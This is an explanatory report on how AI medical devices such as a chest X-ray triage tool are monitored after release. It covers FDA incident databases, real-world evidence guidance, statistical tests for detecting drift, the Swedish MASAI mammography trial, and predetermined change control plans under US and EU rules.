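The database's categories are another difficulty. In counts for June to October 2026 from openFDA, the agency's open-data service, many of the common terms describe physical faults, such as breaks, leaks, flat batteries and implants that fail to bond with bone. Reporters chose "computer software problem" 10,231 times, less often than they chose a term meaning that no suitable term was available (13,293 times). The most common term, used 250,506 times, covers incorrect or imprecise results, so a hospital could use it to classify a single wrong output from the X-ray tool. The hospital would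 have more trouble describing a gradual fall in sensitivity, or a tool that works less well in women than in men. European law defines incidents more broadly, to include a deterioration in performance, but somebody still has to measure the deterioration.

### What the American database contains

Babic and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of MAUDE reports on AI devices. They searched for reports on 823 devices with 510(k) clearance and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone accounted for 594 of these (63%). Triage software of the type that Viz.ai introduced, which has its own product code, accounted for only two reports. The database can't show whether such software rarely fails in a reportable way or whether its failures rarely lead to reports.

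A large number of reports does not show that a product is dangerous either. The researchers stress that the makers of the two most-reported products may be more careful about reporting. Some users of the glucose monitor had made mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A platform for monitoring patients' heart signals had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

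The classifications were unreliable too. Manufacturers and others had labelled 857 reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died had used the glucose monitor, but according to the reports, the device was not involved in either death. In one injury report, a patient's heart scan analysis had wrongly come back negative. The company later traced the mistake to one of its human analysts, not to the software.

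Many reports also lacked basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32% had no date and 30% did not state the reporter's occupation. For medical devices in general, 90% of reports lacked a location, 22% a date and 13% the reporter's occupation. These gaps matter more for AI because its performance depends so much on where it is used and who uses it. Without a location, nobody can check whether the failures cluster in hospitals with a certain scanner. Manufacturers were not always to blame, because some had repeatedly asked users for more information and received no reply.

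Recalls offer a rough check on how much the reports miss. Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no matching entry in either MAUDE or the European safety notices. The researchers matched records by product and company name, so they may have missed some matches. Even so, manufacturers seem to have discovered many faults in other ways, perhaps through their own tests or complaints they did not have to report to a regulator. Similarly, in Lin and colleagues' older sample, 5.8% of AI devices had been recalled but only 5.2% had a reported adverse event.

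Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to their training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use their products. They also suggest that manufacturers check whether similar patients get similar results. This would give the FDA information that no incident report contains. But a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about, and a hospital may not tell it about a new scanner.

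### Do only 9% of AI tools have a surveillance plan?

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports, citing a recent review, that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release. The figure appears to come from *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), which examined the public FDA documents for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023.

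The actual finding is only that 62 of the documents (9.0%) contained a prospective study for postmarket surveillance. A manufacturer could monitor a product without such a study, for example by following a detailed plan for reviewing complaints and checking performance. The public documents also exist mainly to explain why the FDA authorised a device. Since 510(k) clearance does not normally depend on a surveillance plan, a company has little reason to describe one there.

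The true share of AI devices with some kind of plan is therefore unknown and probably well above 9%. Still, the figure shows that a hospital can seldom learn from these documents whether or how a manufacturer will study its product after release. The figure does not cover devices sold in Europe, where every manufacturer must have a plan, though a written plan may not lead to much monitoring.

### What European radiologists recommend

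Cuocolo and colleagues describe how the European Society of Radiology developed its recommendations for surveillance of AI in hospitals. Two specialists drafted 13 statements, and 14 experts voted on them in two rounds. A statement passed if at least 75% of the experts supported it. Eight passed in the first round, and after revisions, 12 had passed by the end of the second.

The central recommendation is that each AI device should come with a platform where hospitals can see continuously collected performance data from the first day of use. The platform should also show how accurate the device was in its original tests, with the statistical uncertainty, so that staff can tell whether it is now doing worse. Manufacturers should review the data periodically, perhaps every six to 12 months, and present the results to their customers.

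The experts want hospitals to collect data through a partly automated system run by dedicated staff. Some manufacturers now rely on doctors to report information voluntarily. The experts also want any hospital to be able to request combined data from all the others that use the product. This would help with rare faults, because a hospital with two unexplained misses could find out whether 50 others had seen the same thing. The society wants common technical standards too, because a radiology department with ten AI tools will not want to check ten separate platforms. An earlier paper from the society, *Guiding AI in radiology*, suggests that the EU's planned system for sharing health data could eventually support this work.

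These proposals address several weaknesses of incident reports. A platform that records every X-ray would supply the total number of uses, which incident reports lack, and would not depend on radiologists filling in forms. But agreement among 14 experts is not evidence that the measures would catch faults sooner. Some measures could also be expensive. For example, hospitals might have to keep producing ordinary versions of AI-enhanced images so that the two can be compared.

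In the first statement, the experts agreed that radiologists do not know enough about the rules. Only 29% of radiologists who used AI devices, in a survey cited in the paper, considered themselves familiar with device regulation and postmarket surveillance. A radiologist who doesn't know that the missed lung might be reportable is unlikely to report it.

### Would enforcing the existing rules be enough?

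Device companies can reply that they already have many duties. They must handle complaints, investigate failures, report serious events and correct dangerous products, and in Europe they must also plan their surveillance and look for trends. On this view, regulators should enforce these rules before writing new ones for AI, because new rules would mostly burden the companies that already comply.

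Some research supports this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six systems for governing AI and rates the FDA's accountability as strong, partly because of MAUDE and the agency's powers to order recalls and withdraw authorisation. Many of the problems Babic and colleagues found also look like failures to apply existing rules. The FDA already asks for the date of an event and the reporter's occupation, and it could send back more reports that omit them. It could also check more often whether a report labelled as a death concerns a death that the device may have caused. Babic and colleagues say there is very little oversight of reporting. Cuocolo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Europe, where the duties are clear in principle but people do not act on them because the detailed requirements and standards are unclear.

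RAPS reported that about two in five of the postmarket studies the FDA required for devices in its breakthrough programme ran late. A late study may still produce useful results, but study requirements should be among the easiest duties to enforce, because the FDA knows which company owes which study and when. If a company ignores a section 522 order, the agency can seek fines or act against the product. However, taking away a product that hospitals depend on could harm patients, so a company may doubt that the FDA would go that far over a late study.

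Stricter enforcement would also leave the largest gap open. If the X-ray tool is slightly less sensitive than its manufacturer claimed, each hospital may see only two or three extra misses a year and have no reason to suspect the software. The regulator might receive no reports even if every hospital and the manufacturer obeyed every reporting rule. Finding a fault like this requires measuring the tool's accuracy across many patients. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, plans to work on this with the FDA, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026).

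## How can real-world evidence show whether a tool still works?

A hospital already stores much of the data needed to detect a small fall in the X-ray tool's sensitivity: the images, the tool's scores, the radiologists' reports and the patients' outcomes. These are real-world data, meaning data that hospitals, insurers and devices collect routinely during care. Real-world evidence is what people conclude about a product from analysing such data.

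Real-world data are hard to use for testing a tool because they were collected for other purposes. Hospitals assign billing codes to get paid, and radiologists write reports for the doctors treating the patients.

### From hospital records to evidence

The FDA's *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025) is the agency's current guidance on when it will rely on real-world evidence. It is not binding and leaves the legal standards for safety and effectiveness unchanged. It applies before and after a device goes on sale, and the uses it lists include ongoing monitoring of AI devices.

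A study needs a more precise question than "Does the tool still work?", such as "Has its sensitivity for collapsed lungs in adults fallen below 85% since the March update?" The second question specifies the patients, the measure and the period, which determine the records the study needs.

The manufacturer then has to show that the data are relevant and reliable. Relevant data cover the device, the outcome and other important facts about patients like those who will use the product, and are recent enough to reflect current practice. Records that don't show which version of the software processed an image would help little with the question about the March update. The FDA also warns that a specialist hospital's records may leave out emergencies, because those patients go to the nearest hospital.

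Reliable data are accurate, reasonably complete and consistent between sites. The FDA wants manufacturers to decide in advance how much missing data is too much and to document each step from the original record to the final dataset. It sets no fixed quality threshold for databases because the same records may be good enough for one decision but not for another.

The study also needs an exact rule for deciding from the records which patients truly had the condition. For example, it might count a patient as having a collapsed lung if the radiologist's report mentions one and a doctor records the diagnosis within 24 hours. The choice of rule can change the result a lot. In the FDA's example, a study that requires two recorded diagnoses of a heart attack instead of one could find far fewer heart attacks. The manufacturer can test its rule against a better source, such as an expert review of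 the images, after deciding how closely the two must agree.

*Real-World Evidence*, by Caños and Tarver, describes AI devices that manufacturers validated with routine records before sale. Two programs that analyse electrical recordings of the heart had to match ultrasound measurements from ordinary care. Ultrasound is a good standard for comparison because it doesn't depend on the program. A radiologist's report is a worse standard for the X-ray tool, because the radiologist saw the tool's flag. Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung and the tool flags 80. If radiologists report all 80 but overlook 5 of the other 20, the records will contain only 95 cases, and the tool's sensitivity will appear to be 84% instead of 80%.

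The study also needs a comparison, such as the tool's earlier performance, a fixed minimum or similar patients treated without the tool. The manufacturer should set the threshold for action before anyone sees the results. The FDA recommends finalising the protocol and analysis plan before reviewing outcomes, and dating and explaining any later change. Otherwise, a company could move the study's start date to exclude a month of poor results. The monitoring plan should also state what happens if the tool's performance crosses the threshold, such as the manufacturer reviewing every missed case within a week.

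One of the FDA's examples is a Class II device that the agency expected many children to use. The FDA ordered the manufacturer to study the device's safety after release. The device's software automatically uploaded data as patients used it, and the manufacturer surveyed the same patients every month about harmful events. The manufacturer linked the two sources to check whether the events were associated with using the device, and compared the results with historical ones. The device met the study's targets, and the FDA accepted that the study had answered its questions.

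### What changed in December 2025

The new guidance replaced a 2017 version. The main change is that a manufacturer may be able to use a database even if it can't obtain individual patients' records. In its press release, the FDA said it had previously insisted on such records, which made most large databases impractical to use. It will now judge the strength of the evidence in each application. Even under the old policy, more than 250 device authorisations since 2016 had included real-world evidence, though the rate had levelled off.

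Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes real-world evidence guidance for device sponsors* describes the changes from a 2023 draft as minimal and says it remains to be seen whether the FDA's device reviewers will accept more of this evidence. One change is a firmer statement that people writing a study's protocol should not have access to its outcomes.

The change will probably help more with implants than with AI. A registry can report how many hip implants failed without identifying anyone. But to calculate the X-ray tool's sensitivity, somebody has to match each flag with the same patient's diagnosis. If a hospital reports ten flags and ten collapsed lungs, the flags could be for those ten patients or for ten others. The hospital could do the matching itself and release only the result, but the FDA would have to trust the hospital's work.

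### What each monitoring method misses

Tracking inputs is the easiest way to monitor a tool. The manufacturer compares the brightness, resolution, scanner type and patients' ages in this month's X-rays with those in the original test. This requires no diagnoses, so the manufacturer can detect a change on the day a hospital replaces a scanner. But the change may not affect accuracy, and with thousands of images a month, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Accuracy can also change while the images stay the same, for example if radiologists start reporting tiny collapses that they used to ignore.

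Tracking outputs means watching how often the tool flags an X-ray. This detects a rise in false alarms well but a rise in missed cases badly. If 10 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises 108 flags. If specificity falls to 80%, it raises 207, which is a large change. If sensitivity falls to 80% instead, it raises 107, only one fewer than before. The number of flags can also change without the tool getting worse, which may explain some of the surge in Epic's sepsis alerts during COVID-19.

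Measuring a tool's accuracy on confirmed cases shows directly whether it still works, but confirmation can take a long time. A doctor may confirm a collapsed lung within hours, whereas a breast cancer that a screening tool missed may not be found for two years. Hospitals also tend to follow up mainly the patients a tool flagged, which shows how many of its flags were right but not how many cases it missed. Average accuracy can also look stable while the tool gets worse for a small group of patients.

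In a sampled review, clinicians reread some of the images without seeing the tool's answer, so the review doesn't rely on reports that the tool may have influenced. But misses are rare. With 1% prevalence, about one unflagged X-ray in 890 shows a collapsed lung if sensitivity is 90%, and about one in 450 if it is 80%. A review of 500 randomly chosen unflagged X-rays would find an average of 0.6 misses at 90% sensitivity and 1.1 at 80%, so reviewers could not tell which sensitivity the tool had. They can estimate sensitivity better by oversampling X-rays that scored just below the threshold, or those from patients who later needed a chest drain, and then correcting for the unequal sampling.

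### How long it takes to notice a worse tool

Suppose a hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day and 1% of them show a collapsed lung. It wants to know if the tool's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The usual approximation for the number of confirmed collapsed lungs it needs is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

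The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, using a one-sided test because only a fall matters, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance. Among 69 patients with a collapsed lung, the tool should miss about 7 if its sensitivity is still 90% and about 14 if it has fallen to 80%. The hospital might therefore act if the tool misses 12 or more.

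The hospital sees one collapsed lung a day, so it needs about 69 days. Ten such hospitals could pool their cases and finish in about a week. Either way, somebody has to establish the diagnosis for about 6,900 X-rays, more than 6,000 of which the tool marked as normal. If the hospitals checked only flagged X-rays, every collapsed lung they found would be one the tool had flagged, and its sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

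Radiologists read every X-ray that a triage tool sorts, so the extra work of checking the tool is mostly extracting their conclusions from the reports. If a hospital used a tool to decide which X-rays nobody needed to read, it would lose this check and have to pay for separate reviews.

Smaller declines take much longer to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% requires about 250 confirmed cases, which would take more than eight months to collect at one hospital or 25 days across ten. Declines within a subgroup are also slow to detect. If a fifth of the cases come from portable machines, one hospital would need almost a year to detect a fall to 80% on those machines.

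Pooling can also hide a decline at a single hospital. If a new scanner reduces sensitivity to 80% at one of the ten hospitals, the pooled figure falls only from 90% to 89%. The hospitals therefore need to look at their separate results as well as the pooled one.

ECRI's work with the FDA may eventually help hospitals with this kind of measurement. Health Data Management reported in November 2026 that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices over time in the hospitals that use them. The details come from ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, who said it was looking for American hospitals to take part but gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. He also said that ECRI had expanded its network for reporting device problems to cover AI and had begun to receive reports. That network has the usual limits of incident reporting. The evaluation project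 could detect gradual declines, but only if enough hospitals join and supply diagnoses for patients the tool did not flag.

### Looking more than once

The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test. If the ten hospitals tested a new batch of cases every week, they would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²), even if the tool never changed. Staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

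A sequential test lets the hospital check the results repeatedly. In one version, the hospital starts with a score of 1, doubles it whenever the tool misses a collapsed lung, and multiplies it by 8/9 whenever the tool finds one. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at 80% sensitivity divided by its probability at 90% (0.2 ÷ 0.1 for a miss and 0.8 ÷ 0.9 for a find). If sensitivity stays at 90%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the hospital checks. If sensitivity is 80% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 75 cases on average, so the hospital can check every day and wait only slightly longer than with the single test.

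This version is poor at catching a tool that gets worse later. After a year of good performance, the score would be so low that a fall to 80% would typically take about another year to raise the alarm. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the score drop below its starting point. However, a CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, so the hospital has to choose a threshold that makes false alarms acceptably rare. Both versions still need confirmed diagnoses, and both are slow to detect a decline much smaller than the one they were designed for.

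### The case for statistically valid monitoring

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals currently monitor AI by hand, sporadically and often after harm. They want formal tests with known error rates and label-efficient monitoring, meaning it gets as much information as possible from each confirmed diagnosis (a "label").

Their framework distinguishes a change in the data from a fall in performance, and offers two tests for the latter. If *M₀* is the tool's performance before deployment and *M₁* is its performance now, the first test raises an alarm when there is good evidence that *M₀ − M₁ > τ*, where *τ* is the largest clinically acceptable fall. The second raises an alarm if *M₁* is below a fixed minimum. The choice of test affects which declines are caught. If *τ* is five percentage points and the minimum is 85%, a tool that drops from 95% to 88% fails only the first test, while one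 that drops from 86% to 84% fails only the second.

The hospital can label fewer cases by testing the model's inputs first and measuring accuracy only if they have changed, but this misses declines that don't show up in the images. Clinicians can then review the cases where the model's confidence is lowest, because models often make more mistakes there, but this can miss errors made with high confidence. Billing codes or laboratory results can sometimes stand in for a confirmed diagnosis, though a billing code may become a worse guide if the hospital changes how it uses the code.

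Dolin and colleagues also consider letting the model keep learning from new patients instead of testing it. They object that such a model has no fixed version to audit, needs frequent labels, and can adapt to random noise and lose accuracy without anyone noticing. They acknowledge gaps in their own proposal. It covers models that predict or diagnose but not generative AI, so it would not help a hospital monitor an AI scribe. It also does not identify what caused a decline in performance, and finding the patients most affected by the decline remains an open problem.

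Another weakness is that a tool passes these tests unless the data show that it has gotten worse. Suppose a small hospital has only 20 confirmed cases and raises an alarm if the tool misses five or more. If sensitivity has fallen to 80%, there is a 63% chance of no alarm. The hospital might take this as reassurance when it had too few cases to detect the decline reliably. A regulator that wants assurance should instead presume that the tool has gotten worse until the data rule that out.

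### When a correct alert looks false

An alarm that predicts deterioration can be hard to judge even with plenty of data, because doctors act on its warnings and may prevent what it predicted. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 60 of whom will deteriorate unless treated. Before doctors see the alerts, 60% of the alerts will appear correct in the records. Once doctors respond and prevent 30 of the 60 deteriorations, only 30% will appear correct, even though the alarm is as accurate as before.

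A manufacturer that retrained the model on these records could make it dangerous. The patients did well because the alarm sounded, but the model would learn that patients with these warning signs usually do well, and might stop flagging them.

The problem is much smaller for the X-ray tool. A collapsed lung is visible on the original X-ray whether or not a doctor later treats it, so an expert can still check the flag. For predictive alarms, a hospital can hide the alerts for a randomly chosen group of patients and compare the predictions with their outcomes. This gives a fair measure of accuracy, but doctors lose a possibly useful warning about some patients. Hiding alerts is easier to justify before anyone has shown that the alarm helps.

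### Comparing patients with and without the tool

Accuracy doesn't show whether patients benefit. The obvious way to find out is to compare patients whose doctors used the tool with patients whose doctors did not, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose the tool has no effect on patients, and doctors mostly use it in emergencies:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergency patients harmed** | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
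| **Other patients harmed** | 2 of 200 (1%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| **All patients harmed** | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |

Overall, patients seem three times as likely to come to harm with the tool. This is confounding, because emergency patients are more likely both to have the tool used in their care and to come to harm. The bias can also favour the tool, for instance if the hospitals that buy it have more radiologists.

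Researchers can compare emergency patients only with other emergency patients, or adjust for many such differences at once. The FDA suggests drawing a diagram of what causes what before choosing the adjustments, because some adjustments distort the result. The X-ray tool is supposed to help by getting urgent X-rays read sooner. If researchers compared only patients who had waited equally long, they would remove the benefit they were trying to measure.

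The FDA describes one manufacturer that compared patients in its trial with patients in a registry who had received another device. The manufacturer adjusted for differences between the groups using characteristics chosen in advance, and the FDA approved the adjustment before the manufacturer analysed any outcomes. This early approval prevents a company from trying several adjustments and reporting the most flattering result. The adjustment can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded, such as how experienced the night staff were.

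### A randomised trial inside routine screening

Random assignment deals with unrecorded differences too, and the Swedish MASAI trial shows that researchers can do it on a large scale within ordinary care. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the trial in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. After each woman's mammogram, the image archive automatically assigned her to this standard reading or to reading with Transpara, an AI program that scores cancer risk from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. Women learned of the trial in their screening invitations and could opt out. An ethics authority waived written consent.

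The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within about two years. Counting them reveals cancers missed among women whose mammograms looked normal, which a review of flagged images can't do. The trial's public registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), appeared three days before the first woman enrolled. It defined success as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher with AI, so the researchers had to show that any increase was within that limit, and failing to detect an increase would not have been enough.

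Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results for about 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (plausible range 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that range is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial succeeded, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In an interim analysis of 80,000 women, AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

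The trial provides much stronger evidence than a comparison of hospitals that bought the software with hospitals that did not. The higher sensitivity should be interpreted cautiously, because detecting more cancers that would never have caused harm also raises sensitivity. The trial also took place under favourable conditions. One centre read all the mammograms, which came from a single make of machine, and nearly all of its 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging.

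MASAI is best seen as a trial of a product that was already on the market. An Australian evaluation, *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, dates Transpara's first regulatory approvals to 2018. It is less clear whether version 1.7.0, which the trial used, had its CE mark when enrolment started in Sweden. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* describes that version as CE-marked, but does not establish that it had the mark on the first day. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency cleared it on June 2, 2021, seven weeks after enrolment started, but American clearance has no legal force in Sweden.

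Other screening programmes can run their own tests. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes a study of Transpara in Norway's national programme. But trials like these are too slow to replace routine monitoring. MASAI's main result appeared almost five years after the first woman enrolled, and it applies to version 1.7.0 of Transpara. A hospital that installs a later version needs other evidence that it works equally well.

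## How can software change after it has been authorised?

When the FDA clears the X-ray tool, it clears the version that the manufacturer tested. The manufacturer will probably want to change that version, and sometimes should. Suppose hospitals start buying a new portable scanner, and the tool misses more collapsed lungs on the scanner's images. Retraining the model on those images could solve the problem, but no regulator would have examined the retrained model.

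Rules on updates have to get improvements to hospitals quickly without making the original review meaningless.

### Locked and adaptive software

A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input, and it changes only when somebody installs a new version. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour as it learns from new data. The manufacturer of the X-ray tool could collect images for six months, retrain the model and release a new locked version. It could also let the tool adjust itself every night at each hospital, but then 200 hospitals would soon have 200 different tools, and a fault found at one might not exist at the others.

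When the FDA first finalised its guidance on planned changes to AI devices, MedTech Dive described the AI devices then on the market as locked. Outsiders can't easily confirm this for a particular product. *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* found that the FDA's public summaries did not reveal which kind of algorithm a device used. One manufacturer's website called its imaging system "adaptive", but the FDA's summary did not mention this.

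Locking the algorithm prevents only some kinds of change. A manufacturer can test a planned update before releasing it, but unplanned changes happen without such a test, for example when a hospital's patients change or a supplier alters a component. The rules on updates deal mainly with planned changes.

### Which changes need another review?

In the United States, the manufacturer of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The manufacturer of a device with premarket approval usually files a supplement to the original application. Under FDA guidance, a software change generally does not need a new 510(k) if it only strengthens cybersecurity or restores the performance that the agency originally cleared. Retraining the X-ray tool would probably need a new 510(k), because retraining is meant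 to change which X-rays the tool flags.

The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a software change is minor, and it records its reasons. If it wrongly treats a change as minor, the FDA may not find out until it inspects the company or a patient is hurt.

In the EU, manufacturers of the highest-risk devices need their notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For most software in Classes IIa and IIb, the manufacturer must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices that the system covers. The notified body then decides whether it needs to check anything further.

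In the EU, some older devices are still on sale under certificates from the previous directives. They lose this temporary permission if the manufacturer makes a "significant change" to their design or intended purpose. European guidance counts a major change to an algorithm as significant, but not a simple bug fix. A manufacturer may therefore put off improving an old product to avoid having to get a new certificate.

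### Approving a change in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for specified changes before making them. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress explicitly authorised them. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, that authorisation came in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022. The software company IntuitionLabs identifies the provision as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

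Under the statute, another company can use only the originally authorised version as a predicate, not a version changed under the plan. Without this limit, a company could claim that its device was equivalent to software the FDA had never reviewed.

The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) reports that the agency had widened the guidance from machine learning to all AI-enabled devices. The current version dates from August 2025 and applies to 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). Broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifecycle has been in draft since January 2025. It was a second-tier priority in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal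 Year 2026*, but the agency has since made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each change and its limits. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change, and what results the change must achieve before release. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

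International regulators agreed on much the same structure in IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which has no legal force. They want acceptance criteria to be quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful. A plan should also state whether every hospital will get the same change and whether updates will install automatically.

### A sample plan for the X-ray tool

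Here is a short, invented plan for the problem with the new portable scanner. A real one would be much longer.

| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| **Description of modifications** | The manufacturer may retrain the model on adult chest X-rays from one named scanner, at most twice a year. Every hospital gets the same version. The intended use and the form of the output stay the same. |
| **Protocol: test set** | The manufacturer sets aside 2,000 X-rays from the new scanner and 2,000 from older ones. In each group, 400 show a collapsed lung. It never uses these images for training. |
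| **Protocol: acceptance thresholds** | On the new scanner, the tool must flag at least 356 of the 400 collapsed lungs (89%) and leave at least 1,424 of the other 1,600 X-rays unflagged (89%). On older scanners, it may have at most 4 more misses and 16 more false alarms than the version the FDA cleared. |
| **Protocol: release and rollback** | Hospitals get two weeks' notice, the new version number and the test results for both versions. The manufacturer restores the old version within 24 hours if the share of X-rays flagged at any hospital doubles or a software fault delays care. |
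| **Impact assessment** | The expected benefit is fewer misses on the new scanner. The main risk is worse performance on older ones, which the manufacturer controls by testing both groups and keeping the old version available. |

With a threshold of 356, the retrained tool could still pass or fail by chance. If its true sensitivity on the new scanner were only 85%, it would have just over a 1% chance of passing that part of the test. If its true sensitivity were 90%, it would have about a 78% chance of passing, so the manufacturer would sometimes have to hold back a reasonably good version. A larger test set would make both mistakes less likely but would require more confirmed cases.

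The manufacturer compares each new version with the one the FDA cleared, not with the previous update. Otherwise, small losses in performance on older scanners could add up even though every update passed.

The plan still has a weakness, because the manufacturer could keep retraining the model until one version passed. If it tried ten versions whose true sensitivity was 85%, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the sensitivity test would be about 12%. The real chance would be lower because all the versions are tested on the same images, but engineers could also learn from each failure how to pass that particular test. A better plan would limit the number of attempts or require new test images after a few failures. IMDRF expects manufacturers to document failures and have a way to prevent the release of a failed version.

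Suppose the manufacturer wants to retrain the tool on children's X-rays so that hospitals can use it on children. The tool's intended use covers only adults, and IMDRF limits these plans to changes within the original intended use. The manufacturer would therefore need a new submission, even if it used the same method and the tool passed an equally demanding test. The manufacturer could still write a plan for improving the tool's performance in a group of adults that the intended use already covers.

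A version that flagged 350 of the 400 collapsed lungs would also fall outside the plan, even if the version in use flagged only 320. The manufacturer could ask the FDA to review the new version in the ordinary way. It could not lower the plan's threshold on its own, because a revised plan usually needs new authorisation.

### Upstream approval that depends on downstream conduct

In an ordinary review, the FDA looks at test results before a product goes on sale. With a change control plan, it approves a test that the manufacturer will run later, and hospitals can receive the new version before anyone at the agency has seen the results. Approval still happens upstream, but it protects patients only if the manufacturer runs the test properly and holds back any version that fails.

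The abandoned Pre-Cert pilot also relied on manufacturers' conduct, but it tried to judge a company's methods and culture in general. A change control plan instead sets a specific test for one product. An FDA inspector can ask for the results and check whether the tool flagged 356 collapsed lungs, which is much easier than judging whether a company is excellent.

This advantage disappears if the plan is vague. A plan to "improve performance on additional scanners" while keeping accuracy "comparable" would permit almost any change, and an inspector would struggle to show that the manufacturer had departed from it.

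Only a small minority of AI devices seem to have a plan. According to an undated notice in Medtech Insight's *Global 'Essential Principles' Of Safety And Performance*, the FDA had authorised around 107 devices with one. The US health department told MedTech Dive in 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. The comparison is rough because the two counts may come from different dates and some of the 107 devices may not use AI. The figures also don't show whether manufacturers find plans too hard to write or update their products too rarely to need them.

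There is little direct evidence on how specific the authorised plans are. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites audits that found that FDA submissions lacked technical details needed to judge a model's reliability and how it changes. That is a reason for concern, but the audits covered submissions in general and did not measure how precise the plans were. A hospital would need to see a plan's thresholds to know how much the product could change without another review.

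These plans also do little about unplanned change. Lee, Choi and colleagues argue in *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* that the American system trusts manufacturers to monitor themselves and provides less structure for drift, which may be riskier than a planned update. The sample plan would control how the manufacturer retrains the tool, but it would not ensure that the manufacturer noticed the new scanner was causing misses.

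*Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* proposes two other arrangements. The first is for regulators and manufacturers to agree on a list of changes that any company may make without premarket review. This would save small firms from writing their own plans, but a change that is safe in one product may be dangerous in another. The second is for authorisation to expire after a fixed period, such as five years, so that the regulator could review the accumulated changes. An expiry date would work well alongside change control plans, because someone outside the company would have to look at the software again.

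### Changes determined in advance under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes do not count as substantial if its provider determined them in advance and documented them for the original assessment.

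The AI Act doesn't set out a three-part plan like the American one, and it doesn't replace the Medical Device Regulation's rules on changes. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the AI Act and still need to involve its notified body under the Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act's high-risk duties had not begun to apply to medical devices by December 2026, so there is no record of how assessors treat such changes in practice.

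Stable accuracy may not show that a system is still the one that assessors approved. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes software that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds new fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's own engineers also modify it. Its accuracy stays stable, but its explanations become useless to clinicians, who want a full reassessment. Ferrario would treat it as a different system unless the original documentation had provided for such changes. A change control plan that tested only accuracy would not have detected the faulty explanations.

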